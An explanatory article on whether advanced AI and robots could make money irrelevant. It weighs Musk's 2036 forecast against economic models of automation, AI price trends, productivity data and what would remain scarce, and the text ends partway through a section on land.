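# Will advanced AI make money irrelevant, and does economic competitiveness matter until then?

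## What does it mean to say that AI will make money irrelevant?

Some AI developers and investors expect AI and robots to produce so many goods and services that money will lose its importance. Their forecast assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work people can do. Others accept that such a world may come but worry about the transition period, the years before AI and robots do most work. Wealth and power may change hands permanently in those years, which would give people, companies and countries a reason to stay economically strong until the transition ends. Whether the two views conflict depends on what the forecasters mean by money losing its importance, and they have meant several things.

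The best-known version of this claim comes from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him how his companies would earn money in ten years. He replied that "money won't matter in 2036" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk argued that people want money only for goods and services such as food, housing, transport and entertainment. He expected AI to supply the intelligence to produce these things and humanoid robots to supply the physical labour. With enough robots, he said, output would exceed anything people could consume, and nobody would need money to get a share of it. He allowed that a world war or a pandemic could upset the forecast. When Beddoes asked whether he would sell the robots, he conceded that people would need money "between now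 and then".

### Why Musk expects prices to fall

Musk proposed that the US Treasury send people cheques. Beddoes objected that this would cause inflation, and Musk answered that the real problem would be deflation, a general fall in prices. He said that if output rises by 1,000 per cent, a government can create a lot of new money and prices will still fall, as long as the money supply grows more slowly than output.

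The argument is easier to check with a standard identity in economics, M × V = P × Y, where M is the stock of money, V is the number of times a year that each dollar changes hands, P is the price level and Y is output. Suppose output rises by 1,000 per cent, making it eleven times as large, while the money stock grows fivefold and V stays the same. Prices then fall to five-elevenths of their present level, or about 45 per cent. Someone with $10,000 in the bank could buy what costs $22,000 today, and someone with a $10,000 debt would owe the equivalent of $22,000 today.

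Deflation makes each dollar buy more, so AI can cause deflation and also make money irrelevant only if the extra goods hardly matter to the buyer.

Musk has said that only AI and robots can save the United States from bankruptcy, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that deflation would make the national debt heavier in real terms. In the example above, the debt would still become easier to carry, because national income in dollars (P × Y) grows fivefold along with the money stock, and the ratio of existing debt to income falls to a fifth of its former level. If the money stock had not grown, dollar income and the debt ratio would have stayed the same. The relief therefore comes from creating money, which abundant output allows a government to do without inflation.

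The weak point is the assumption that V stays the same. The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, written from the free-market Austrian school of economics, argues that the value of money also depends on how much of it people want to hold. If people hoard cash because they expect lower prices next year, V falls and prices drop further. If they come to believe that money will be useless by 2036, they have good reason to spend it before then, and prices could rise. The article also discusses why anyone would need cheques if money does not matter. It argues that the cheques belong to the transition, which agrees with Musk's own concession.

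### Khosla's condition and Acemoglu's pledge

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, accepted Musk's prediction on one condition. He wrote on X that money will not matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traces this condition to Khosla's 2024 essay, which argued that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor amplified human brainpower, whereas AI substitutes for it. That makes possible both mass abundance and a world in which a small elite thrives while everyone else loses pay and security. Which of these happens depends on elected officials, and Khosla favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He has also forecast about five years of cost-cutting and rising productivity, followed by a decade of falling prices.

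The Marxist-influenced economists Riccardo Bellofiore and Giovanna Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, accuse Musk of confusing the ability to produce with the right to access what is produced. They note that the world already knows how to produce enough food for everyone, yet people still starve. This example supports their argument less than they want it to, because famines kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, in large part thanks to greater production. But it does show that predicting how much will be produced is different from predicting who will get it.

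Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, tested Musk's sincerity. He asked why Musk wouldn't pledge to give his whole fortune to charity by 2036 if money won't matter then. Acemoglu put the fortune at about $1 trillion and wanted an impartial body to approve the charities. Lake (2026) reports in *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune* that Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Musk's fortune had already fallen from a peak of $1.4 trillion to around $700 billion along with SpaceX's share price, according to Financial Express' *'I'm actually going to'* (2026).

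The pledge works like a bet. It costs the giver something, and helps the charities, only if the fortune is still useful in 2036, so someone who is sure it won't be expects to lose nothing by promising it for that date. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a person might keep a fortune for reasons other than spending it.

Musk has since announced something much smaller. In October 2026 he promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, which The Pulse of NH's *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* valued at nearly $11 billion, or 1.2 per cent of his wealth. In November he raised this to two shares, worth about $18 billion in total. Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) reports that SpaceX will issue one of them and Musk will give the other himself, once he is free to transfer his stock in June 2027. His own part is therefore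 about $9 billion. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so the gift is worth having only if money keeps some importance for a good while yet.

### Four claims in one phrase

Economists usually describe money by what people use it for. It is a medium of exchange, which sellers accept because others will accept it from them in turn. It is a unit of account, the common measure in which people state prices, wages and debts. It is also a store of value, which lets someone earn today and spend in ten years' time. Musk's argument to Beddoes concerns a household buying things to consume, and so touches mainly on exchange. That leaves room for at least four different claims:

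- Money disappears as an institution, so that nobody pays, keeps accounts or saves in it.
- Ordinary goods become so cheap that income hardly constrains anyone.
- Saving now in order to spend after AGI is a poor strategy.
- Relative wealth, or how much one person owns compared with others, stops mattering.

Musk has claimed outright that money itself will disappear. On a podcast in November 2025 he said that "money disappears as a concept" once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, because nobody would then need it as a "database for labor allocation". Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, explains that wages steer people towards the work that others want done and determine what each worker can claim in return. If nobody works for pay, money loses that use, but it may keep others. Royle asks, for example, what would decide who gets the larger home in the better location. According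 to the Mises Institute's article, managers also need prices to compare different ways of making a thing, and need them more as production grows more complex. A sufficiently capable AI could perhaps plan production without prices, but that is a further assumption, and it doesn't follow from consumer goods being cheap.

People can still use money when goods are very cheap. Most households in rich countries drink tap water without thinking about its price, yet the water company still sends a bill. If food, clothing, medical advice and transport became as cheap as tap water, the result would be post-scarcity, in the sense that everyone could easily have the basics and most ordinary goods, but people would still have bank accounts. Money can also nearly disappear without abundance. In Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, the currency collapsed, the state came to pay most wages in rations and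 goods, and the country went hungry.

The claim about saving is practical advice. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Musk had told people not to save for retirement, and OpenAI has warned its investors that the role of money after AGI is hard to predict. Savings could become useless because everything a retired person wants is nearly free, or because a war destroys them or a government confiscates them. In the case of war or confiscation, the advice would be right even without abundance. Goods could also become cheap while savings still bought land, influence or earlier access to whatever remained scarce, in which case saving would have been worthwhile. Economists and investors disagree about how much people should save. Musk's advice covers only money meant for after the transition, since he agrees that people will need money until then.

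Musk's own account of his wealth counts against the claim that relative wealth stops mattering, at least for now. He told Beddoes that only about a quarter of his fortune would remain after income tax and inheritance tax, and that its real benefit to him is temporary control over the direction of his companies. At SpaceX he holds more than 80 per cent of the votes, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Bellofiore and Vertova call his remark about control the most important sentence of the interview, because it concedes that wealth is command over the future as well as a means of buying things. Someone who has all the goods they want can still care a great deal about who decides where data centres go. Musk answers that control of companies will stop mattering too, once AI is clever enough to be in charge, but that is a prediction about who governs,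 and material abundance alone would not make it true.

Relative wealth could also stop mattering while people still use money. Many countries allocate donor organs by medical need, and some cities allocate school places by lottery, so a rich family has no advantage in getting either, though it still pays for everything else. A society could extend such rules to beachfront land or political influence and keep its currency, but, as in Khosla's argument, it would have to choose to do so.

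### Capital, competitiveness and the value of another dollar

People get income mainly from labour and capital. Labour income is pay for work. Capital income goes to the owners of productive assets, such as factories, data centres and robots, and to the holders of financial claims on them, such as shares. Most households live mainly on pay. If robots take over the work, pay shrinks and the income goes to whoever owns the robots, which is why Beddoes asked Musk what people would live off. Musk's cheques would replace lost pay with a transfer from the state, while the gift of shares spreads a little of the capital itself. Fredrik NG Andersson, a Lund University economist interviewed in *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), expects the ownership of capital to become more important if people's livelihoods no longer depend on work, and sees this as an argument for spreading ownership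 more widely.

Economic competitiveness is the ability to hold or raise a share of income, markets or productive capacity relative to others. For a person it means earning power, and a worker may now have to compete with AI systems as well as other workers. Someone who owns shares or land has a claim on income that does not depend on competing for work. A company competes for customers, staff and finance, and goes out of business if it loses for long enough. A country does not go out of business, and it can even gain when a neighbour becomes more productive, because its imports get cheaper. But it can lose capacity that it cannot quickly buy back in a crisis. Musk told Beddoes that Chinese firms had a good chance of leading in AI at some point, and pointed to China's electricity supply and its robot makers. Productive capacity of this kind could matter a good deal even if consumers everywhere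 were growing richer.

Absolute gains (having more than before) differ from relative gains (having a larger share than others). Suppose two countries have equal populations and an income of $50,000 per person, and AI raises income per person to $100,000 in one and $400,000 in the other. Both have made absolute gains, but the slower-growing country has suffered a relative loss because its share of their joint income has fallen from a half to a fifth.

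Economists often measure wellbeing with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Incomes have doubled once in the slower country and three times in the faster one, so under this assumption their people have gained one and three units of wellbeing. The last doubling in the faster country raised income by $200,000 per person but added only as much wellbeing as the $50,000 increase in the slower country.

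This assumption supports Musk's claim only in part. It implies that an extra dollar matters less as people grow richer, but not that it ever stops mattering, because each doubling of income adds as much wellbeing as the one before. For money to become irrelevant, wellbeing has to level off at some point, which is a stronger assumption. Logarithmic utility also counts only a person's own income, so it leaves out the concerns of someone who minds being poorer than the neighbours, or of a government that fears a stronger rival.

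### Keynes, Marx and the Culture

The hope that production will one day exceed need is much older than AI. Musk's forecast reminds Andersson of Karl Marx, who also imagined a society in which markets and money lose their function. Marx thought this required common ownership of the means of production, while Musk expects private companies to bring it about by accumulating capital and building robots.

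In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He concluded that humanity would by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, and that a fifteen-hour working week would be enough to satisfy people's remaining urge to work.

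Keynes was right about income. He assumed there would be no major wars and no great growth in population. Both happened, but income per person in the United States and Britain is already within the range he predicted. The fifteen-hour week he expected has not arrived, and full-time jobs still take more than twice that many hours. Royle says that productivity soared and leisure did not, which is slightly harsh, since working weeks have shortened since 1930 and retirement has lengthened.

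Logarithmic utility offers one explanation. A worker who is eight times richer gets eight times as many goods for an extra hour's work, but each of those goods adds an eighth as much wellbeing. The extra hour adds as much wellbeing as before, so the worker has no reason to give it up. Keynes had expected people to reach a point of having enough, but he recognised the main difficulty, which is that some needs might have no limit. He had in mind needs whose satisfaction makes people feel superior to others, as opposed to needs they feel whatever their neighbours have. His mistake about working hours is evidence against the idea that people stop wanting more at some income. It is weaker evidence about a world in which machines do the work better than any person, because people chose to keep working for pay that employers might not offer after AGI.

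Keynes also expected a transition before abundance. For another hundred years, he wrote, people would have to keep treating avarice and precaution as virtues, because only these could lead humanity out of economic necessity. Musk similarly admits that money matters until abundance arrives, though he expects the transition to take ten years rather than a century.

Musk's preferred picture of what follows comes from the Culture novels (1987–2012) of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which he named both on the 2025 podcast and in the interview with Beddoes. The Culture is a civilisation of humans and machines spread across space, in which vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run ships, habitats and production. Nobody has to work, and nobody uses money. Bellofiore and Vertova object that Musk borrows the Minds and the abundance but leaves out the social arrangements, since Banks, a socialist,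 gave the Culture neither bosses nor private property in the usual sense. Beddoes worried instead that humans in the novels have very little agency compared with the Minds. Musk thought they had some, "in their small way".

Some things stay scarce in Iain M. Banks's Culture, a society whose citizens can have almost any object they ask for. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a famous composer is to conduct a new work in a venue too small for everyone who wants to attend. People start trading favours for seats and come close to reinventing money.

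## Could AI make goods and services that cheap, and is it happening?

Forecasters have to explain how today's economy would turn into one where machines make almost anything on request, which Iain Banks could assume in his fiction. Their explanation depends on whether production continues to need people.

### How machines could outgrow the workforce

A firm that buys more machines today also needs people to run, repair and supervise them. The working population grows slowly, if at all, so there is less labour available for each extra machine. AI and robots could remove this limit in stages, with software taking over office work and robots taking over physical work, until machines also build the robots, chips and power stations. Machines could then produce more machines without extra workers, as long as there is enough compute, energy and materials to build and run them.

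Suppose robots and equipment do all the work, and $100 of equipment produces $40 of goods a year. People consume half of that and invest the other half in new equipment, while $5 of the old equipment wears out. The stock of equipment grows from $100 to $115, or 15 per cent a year, without any new invention. If better technology raises yearly output from $40 to $60, growth rises to 25 per cent and stays there. In an economy short of workers, the same invention would make everyone richer once, and growth would then return to its old rate.

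Trammell uses this difference in *Capital in the 22nd Century* to show that the machine-driven economy has not arrived. If it had, each big invention would have raised the growth rate permanently, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

Economists distinguish the two situations by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of using capital. Capital and labour are gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. Trammell illustrates complements with hammers, because a third hammer adds little when its owner has only two hands.

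The table shows what this means for income if capital grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same. It starts with 100 workers and 100 units of capital, which produce 50 units of output. The figures are invented, but they follow from the formula economists normally use for this purpose.

| | Output | Return on one unit of capital | Total income of capital owners | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
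| Starting point | 50 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ten times the capital, gross complements (elasticity 0.5) | 91 | 0.008 | 8 | 83 |
| Ten times the capital, gross substitutes (elasticity 2) | 217 | 0.16 | 165 | 52 |
| Ten times the capital, perfect substitutes | 275 | 0.25 | 250 | 25 |

If capital and labor are gross complements, output in this example can never pass 100, however much capital people accumulate. The return on each unit of capital falls so fast that capital owners end up with a third of their former income, while wages more than triple. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, a machine can do anything a worker can, so the return does not fall and all the extra output goes to the capital owners.

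The evidence suggests that capital and labour are complements in the present economy. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. He also points out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The abundance forecast therefore requires a break with the past that better or more numerous machines of the present kind would not bring about.

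### Restrepo's economy run on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out how an economy would behave after that break. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI developer Anthropic. His model treats production as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, or computers can do it at some cost in compute:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of one kind of work done, L is the human labour used for it, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If replacing an hour of a lawyer's drafting takes 50 units of compute, then 500 units replace ten hours.

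Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is needed for output to grow indefinitely, and its value rises without limit if its quantity does not keep growing. His suggested examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without its price soaring. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and, half-jokingly, academic economics.

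Restrepo's main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of this work, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until automating it was worth the compute. Restrepo accepts that people could keep doing some bottleneck work through comparative advantage, the principle that even a less able producer gains by specialising in what it does relatively well. But they could never supply enough of it by themselves for an economy that keeps growing, so computers must do some of it too.

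Once computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, the way the economy combines its inputs changes. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything that workers do, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. Economists call this linear in compute, because each extra unit adds the same amount of output as the one before. It resembles the bottom row of the table.

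If H is 1,000 units and the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, people produce half of its output. If compute grows to 99,000 units, total output is 50 times larger and people produce 1 per cent of it. Their work still produces as much as before, but its share has shrunk because the economy has grown.

Wages follow from the same formula. Employers pay workers the value of the compute their work saves. If a unit of compute yields $1,000 of output a year, and replacing a nurse takes 80 units, the nurse earns $80,000. A hundredfold increase in compute would not change that wage. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise employers would automate the job. So wages stay positive, but as compute grows, labour's share of national income heads towards zero and the owners of compute receive nearly all the rest.

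The model fits poorly with the claim that money will stop mattering. Output in the model grows without limit, but compute always has a price because each additional unit increases output. A nurse in this economy earns a fixed amount while the owners of data centres keep getting richer.

Restrepo then adds science, which kinder results follow from. If computers can also do research, discoveries make every unit of compute more productive, and output grows at the rate

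g(Y) = g(Q) × (1 + 1/β)

where g(Q) is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent. The formula also implies that wages rise with technology, in this case by 10 per cent a year, which would double a worker's purchasing power about every seven years. So in Restrepo's model ordinary workers become steadily richer from their wages alone only if AI keeps making discoveries. Even then growth does not run away to infinity, because that would require compute itself to grow explosively.

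### What Restrepo assumes

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. This is close to the usual meaning of AGI, except that he asks only whether computers could do the work, however much compute it takes. He includes physical work, for which he counts energy along with compute and supposes that computers control suitable machines. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch, arguing that enough compute can make up for its absence, and questions whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of superhuman ones. Some people surely would, though he could treat their preference as meaning that automating the work takes more compute.

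He also assumes that compute grows without limit, but he does not model the building of chip factories or power stations that would make this possible. The model therefore takes as given much of what the abundance forecast needs to explain. His own figures suggest that the world's computing capacity is still far below that of all human brains combined. He puts computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, from a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times the world's computing capacity. That capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace it would take roughly 26 years to catch up. This is a rough guide to scale and a poor forecast, because companies have since built data centres faster and AI may need far less computation than a brain does for the same work.

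Competitive markets are another assumption. A few companies that controlled most of the compute could charge more for it than the model allows.

Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But this works only if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo admits that his proof fails if such inputs are scarce, though he expects AI to expand their supply.

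The guarantee also doesn't protect each worker during the transition. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If algorithm quality is the main constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how to do it. Workers then take a sudden pay cut when they lose the last task that uses their skill, while those with skills that AI still lacks can earn a large premium.

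### Why a 99 per cent price cut may feel like a fivefold raise

Restrepo's model has a single kind of output, so it leaves out what happens when some goods become cheap and others do not. A household that spends 100 a month might spend 80 on goods whose prices then fall by 99 per cent, and 20 on things whose prices stay the same. The same basket would then cost 0.8 + 20 = 20.8, so the household's money would go about 4.8 times as far.

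A fivefold rise in living standards would be extraordinary, since Britain's last one took more than a century. But it is far less than the hundredfold gain that the 99 per cent figure suggests. Even if the cheaper goods became free, the household could buy only five times its old basket, because the goods that did not get cheaper made up a fifth of its original spending. After the 99 per cent price cut, those goods make up 96 per cent of the cost of the same basket.

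This is one half of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which activities with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending. The other half is that their prices tend to rise. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as a barber did in 1930 but earns far more, because barbers could leave for better-paid work in industries where productivity has grown. The higher wages make haircuts more expensive. If the unchanged part of the household's basket doubled in price for this reason, the basket would cost 40.8, and the gain would be less than 2.5-fold.

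The household might change what it buys. If it kept spending 80% of its budget on the cheap goods, it would get a hundred times as many of them, and by the usual measure its standard of living would rise about fortyfold. People might conceivably want that much more film, software or medical advice, but it is harder to imagine anyone wanting a hundred times as much food or clothing. So how rich cheap goods make people depends on how willing they are to substitute those goods for the things that remain expensive, which is the household's version of complements and substitutes.

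Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to production in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, output depends on many tasks that complement one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit the whole. Even with an infinite amount of every task but one, output can rise no higher than that last task permits. A machine can completely replace a person at any single task, but an economy can automate one task after another for a very long time and still depend on people, because the tasks they still do limit total output.

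### The price of AI

The forecast fits the price of AI itself best. According to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reported on 28 September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of doctoral-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

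Earlier work found slower but still very fast declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a fixed score on various tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch's higher number comes from a single test, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated backwards. Epoch also found that the fall slows after a level of performance is first reached, from 66 per cent a quarter to around 32 per cent. Even the slower rate would cut a price by nearly four-fifths in a year.

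The rapid fall in prices applies to AI that is no longer the best available. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the prices of cheap models had halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.6 years, while the prices of flagship models showed hardly any trend. One reason is that developers charge, on average, 31.5 times as much for models that reason at length before answering as for other models. Firms that need the best AI to beat their rivals have therefore not benefited from the falling prices available to firms that can use last year's models.

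The cost of renting chips is not following the price of their output either. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for AI, had moved in the opposite direction to the cost of renting AI processors. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek account of the same data, reports that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip rose during the year, while token prices fell sharply after a summer peak. It attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the decline may therefore come out of developers' margins, which cannot shrink forever. The rising rents fit Restrepo's picture, in which compute is the scarce input.

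Customers' use of AI soared in 2026, but growth in their spending on it slowed sharply, most of all among the firms that use it most. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, said businesses could now do a lot with a fairly cheap model. In Trammell's terms, the share of budgets spent on AI levels off if labour is still the bottleneck, and keeps rising once it is not. The slowdown suggests that labour is still the bottleneck, but a few months of data are too little to tell.

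### Programmers and productivity

Cheap AI makes people richer only when it raises the output of things they want. Software is a good test because AI is already very good at writing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

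That is a count of intermediate products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Jones and Tonetti's weak links would produce this pattern. If coding had been 36 per cent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting it to users. People's limited time for new software may also hold down downloads. AI systems can take over some of the other steps, which should narrow the gap between coding and releases.

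Across the US economy, output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026) and 2.2 per cent over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but Mutikani (2026), in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, warns that quarterly figures are volatile. The bureau may yet raise its third-quarter estimate, which it published on 5 November, because Axios reported later that month that the government had revised economic growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

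US labour productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI can explain only part of this increase, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT appeared. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), based on figures that the bureau has since revised, found the strongest productivity trend since the revival of 1997 to 2005. It also found that few firms outside the technology sector had adopted AI widely, so the effect could grow.

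These rates are far below what abundance would require. In Musk's example of falling prices, output rose by 1,000 per cent. At 2.2 per cent growth a year, that would take 110 years. To reach that level by 2036, the economy would have to grow by about 27 per cent a year, starting now.

The share of output that goes to labour fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Restrepo and Trammell expect such a fall once machines can replace workers. But the share has been falling since around 2000, so the record low is weak evidence that AI has played much part in it.

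Robots matter more to the abundance claim than software does, because most household spending goes on food, housing and transport. If robots were replacing labour on a large scale, manufacturing would be among the first places to show it. Output per hour in US manufacturing rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent in the third quarter, and factories used more hours of labour than in the quarter before. Productivity rose faster, at 2.2 per cent, among makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery, but fell among makers of food, clothing and other non-durables. One quarter is weak evidence about a technology that might spread over a decade, but there is no sign in these figures that machines have started to reproduce themselves without human labour. A better early sign would be a fall in the time robots and factories take to produce enough to replace themselves, because that time limits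 how fast they can multiply.

### AI is making some goods more expensive

US consumer prices have not fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) reports an average rise of about 4 per cent a year, and The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026) reports a private estimate of 4 per cent for the latest twelve months. These figures are not good evidence against AI making goods and services cheaper, because war with Iran has pushed up energy costs, as CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) explains, and the general level of prices also depends on the money supply.

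Comparing the price of one good with another avoids that problem, and it shows that AI is making some products more expensive. Data centres need large amounts of memory, which phones and computers also use. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports IDC's forecast that the average smartphone will cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, while shipments of phones and computers each fall by about 14 per cent.

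Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The Korea Times reports that US computer prices rose by nearly 10 per cent in the year to September. The activist outlet Fight Back! News reports in *Inflation higher than predicted in October* (2026) that television prices rose by 3.3 per cent in October alone, and also attributes the rise to demand for components.

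Computers and televisions had been getting cheaper for decades before these price increases. The increases probably won't be permanent, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more memory factories, but those take years, and IDC expects shipments to fall again in 2027. The increases do follow from using machines to build more machines, because the factories, chips and power used to expand AI can't be used to make consumer goods in the meantime. If the expansion continues for a decade, consumers may go on competing with it for the same materials.

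### How fast could growth become?

Abundance within a decade or two would require growth far above historical rates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. At that rate, an economy doubles every 2.6 years and becomes eleven times larger in nine. The fastest scenario the post cites from Jones's work reaches 13 per cent by 2040, a rate at which an elevenfold increase takes about twenty years.

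The blogger's main reason is that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The argument for such high numbers is that if AI can do research, it can improve machines and speed up its own improvement, with each round of automation producing ideas that bring the next one sooner. Growth keeps accelerating as long as this continues, which economists call explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their model and still mostly get modest numbers. They first measured how much past growth came from automation. Machines got better at the tasks they performed at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did, and the economy gained as machines took over more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while everything else improved as it did, they would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity up to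 2023, which is the growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain.

If this historical pattern continues, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Growth accelerates, but the tasks that people still perform hold it back. In another version, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the weak links eventually disappear, and income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date is best read as when something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would become the limit.

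The numbers deserve some caution because the paper is marked as preliminary and uses ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step the paper calls heroic. A few weeks before the present version came out, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted much slower results from the paper, with output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. If revisions can move the explosion by decades, the date alone is weak evidence of when it would happen.

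Estimates that cover only the next few years are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper in which Acemoglu, the economist who challenged Musk to give away his fortune, calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points. Both estimates are based on the share of tasks that AI could help with at the time, and AI has improved so much since then that the lower one in particular looks out of date.

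Most of the disagreement is about the last tasks left to automate. Economists who expect slow growth accept that full automation would make growth explosive, as their own models imply. They doubt that it will come soon, because past waves of automation left plenty of work that only people could do, and AI that handles 90 per cent of a job still leaves someone to do the rest. Optimists reply that AGI would by definition handle the rest as well. History is a weaker guide to AGI, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks in general, but it is more useful for physical work, where robots must be built one by one, and for tasks that people reserve for themselves by law or preference.

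*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that large gains will come late, only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that the dangers could come sooner because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that is superb at software to break into a bank or a virology laboratory. People could therefore live for years with AI that is powerful enough to disrupt the economy and still pay for almost everything they use.

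## What would stay scarce, and would it still be priced?

Some things could stay scarce even if every job were automated. Machines can end a shortage only if they can make more of the thing itself or a good substitute. They can do this for clothes and steel, but not for the centre of Paris or an hour of a particular person's time.

Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that scarcity is already shifting to the physical inputs AI consumes and to live human events. It notes that a record 159 million people attended the concert company Live Nation's shows in 2025, while AI output was getting cheaper. The attendance figure is weak evidence because, for the first time, most of those people were outside the United States, so some of the growth may come from the company's expansion abroad.

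### Energy, materials and compute

Energy, materials and compute are scarce at any given time, but producers can supply more of them later. Tyssedal (2025) explains in *What is a positional good?* that the economist Fred Hirsch regarded this as the ordinary kind of scarcity, which eases as technology improves.

Electricity would become less scarce, but scarcity wouldn't disappear, because people would find uses for the extra supply. Compute never becomes free in Restrepo's model, and the same reasoning applies to the electricity that runs it. A household might stop noticing its electricity bill while companies still bid against each other for power to run more AI.

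Very fast growth would also reach physical limits soon. The Earth intercepts roughly 9,000 times as much solar energy as people now use from all sources. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, the rate that Bayesian Investor forecasts for the economy, it would equal all the sunlight the Earth intercepts in about 35 years. Greater efficiency or power stations in space could postpone the limit.

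### A hundred beach houses

The supply of land is harder to increase. Robots could make houses very cheap to build, and faster transport could bring more places within an hour of a city, but neither would create more land beside a popular beach.

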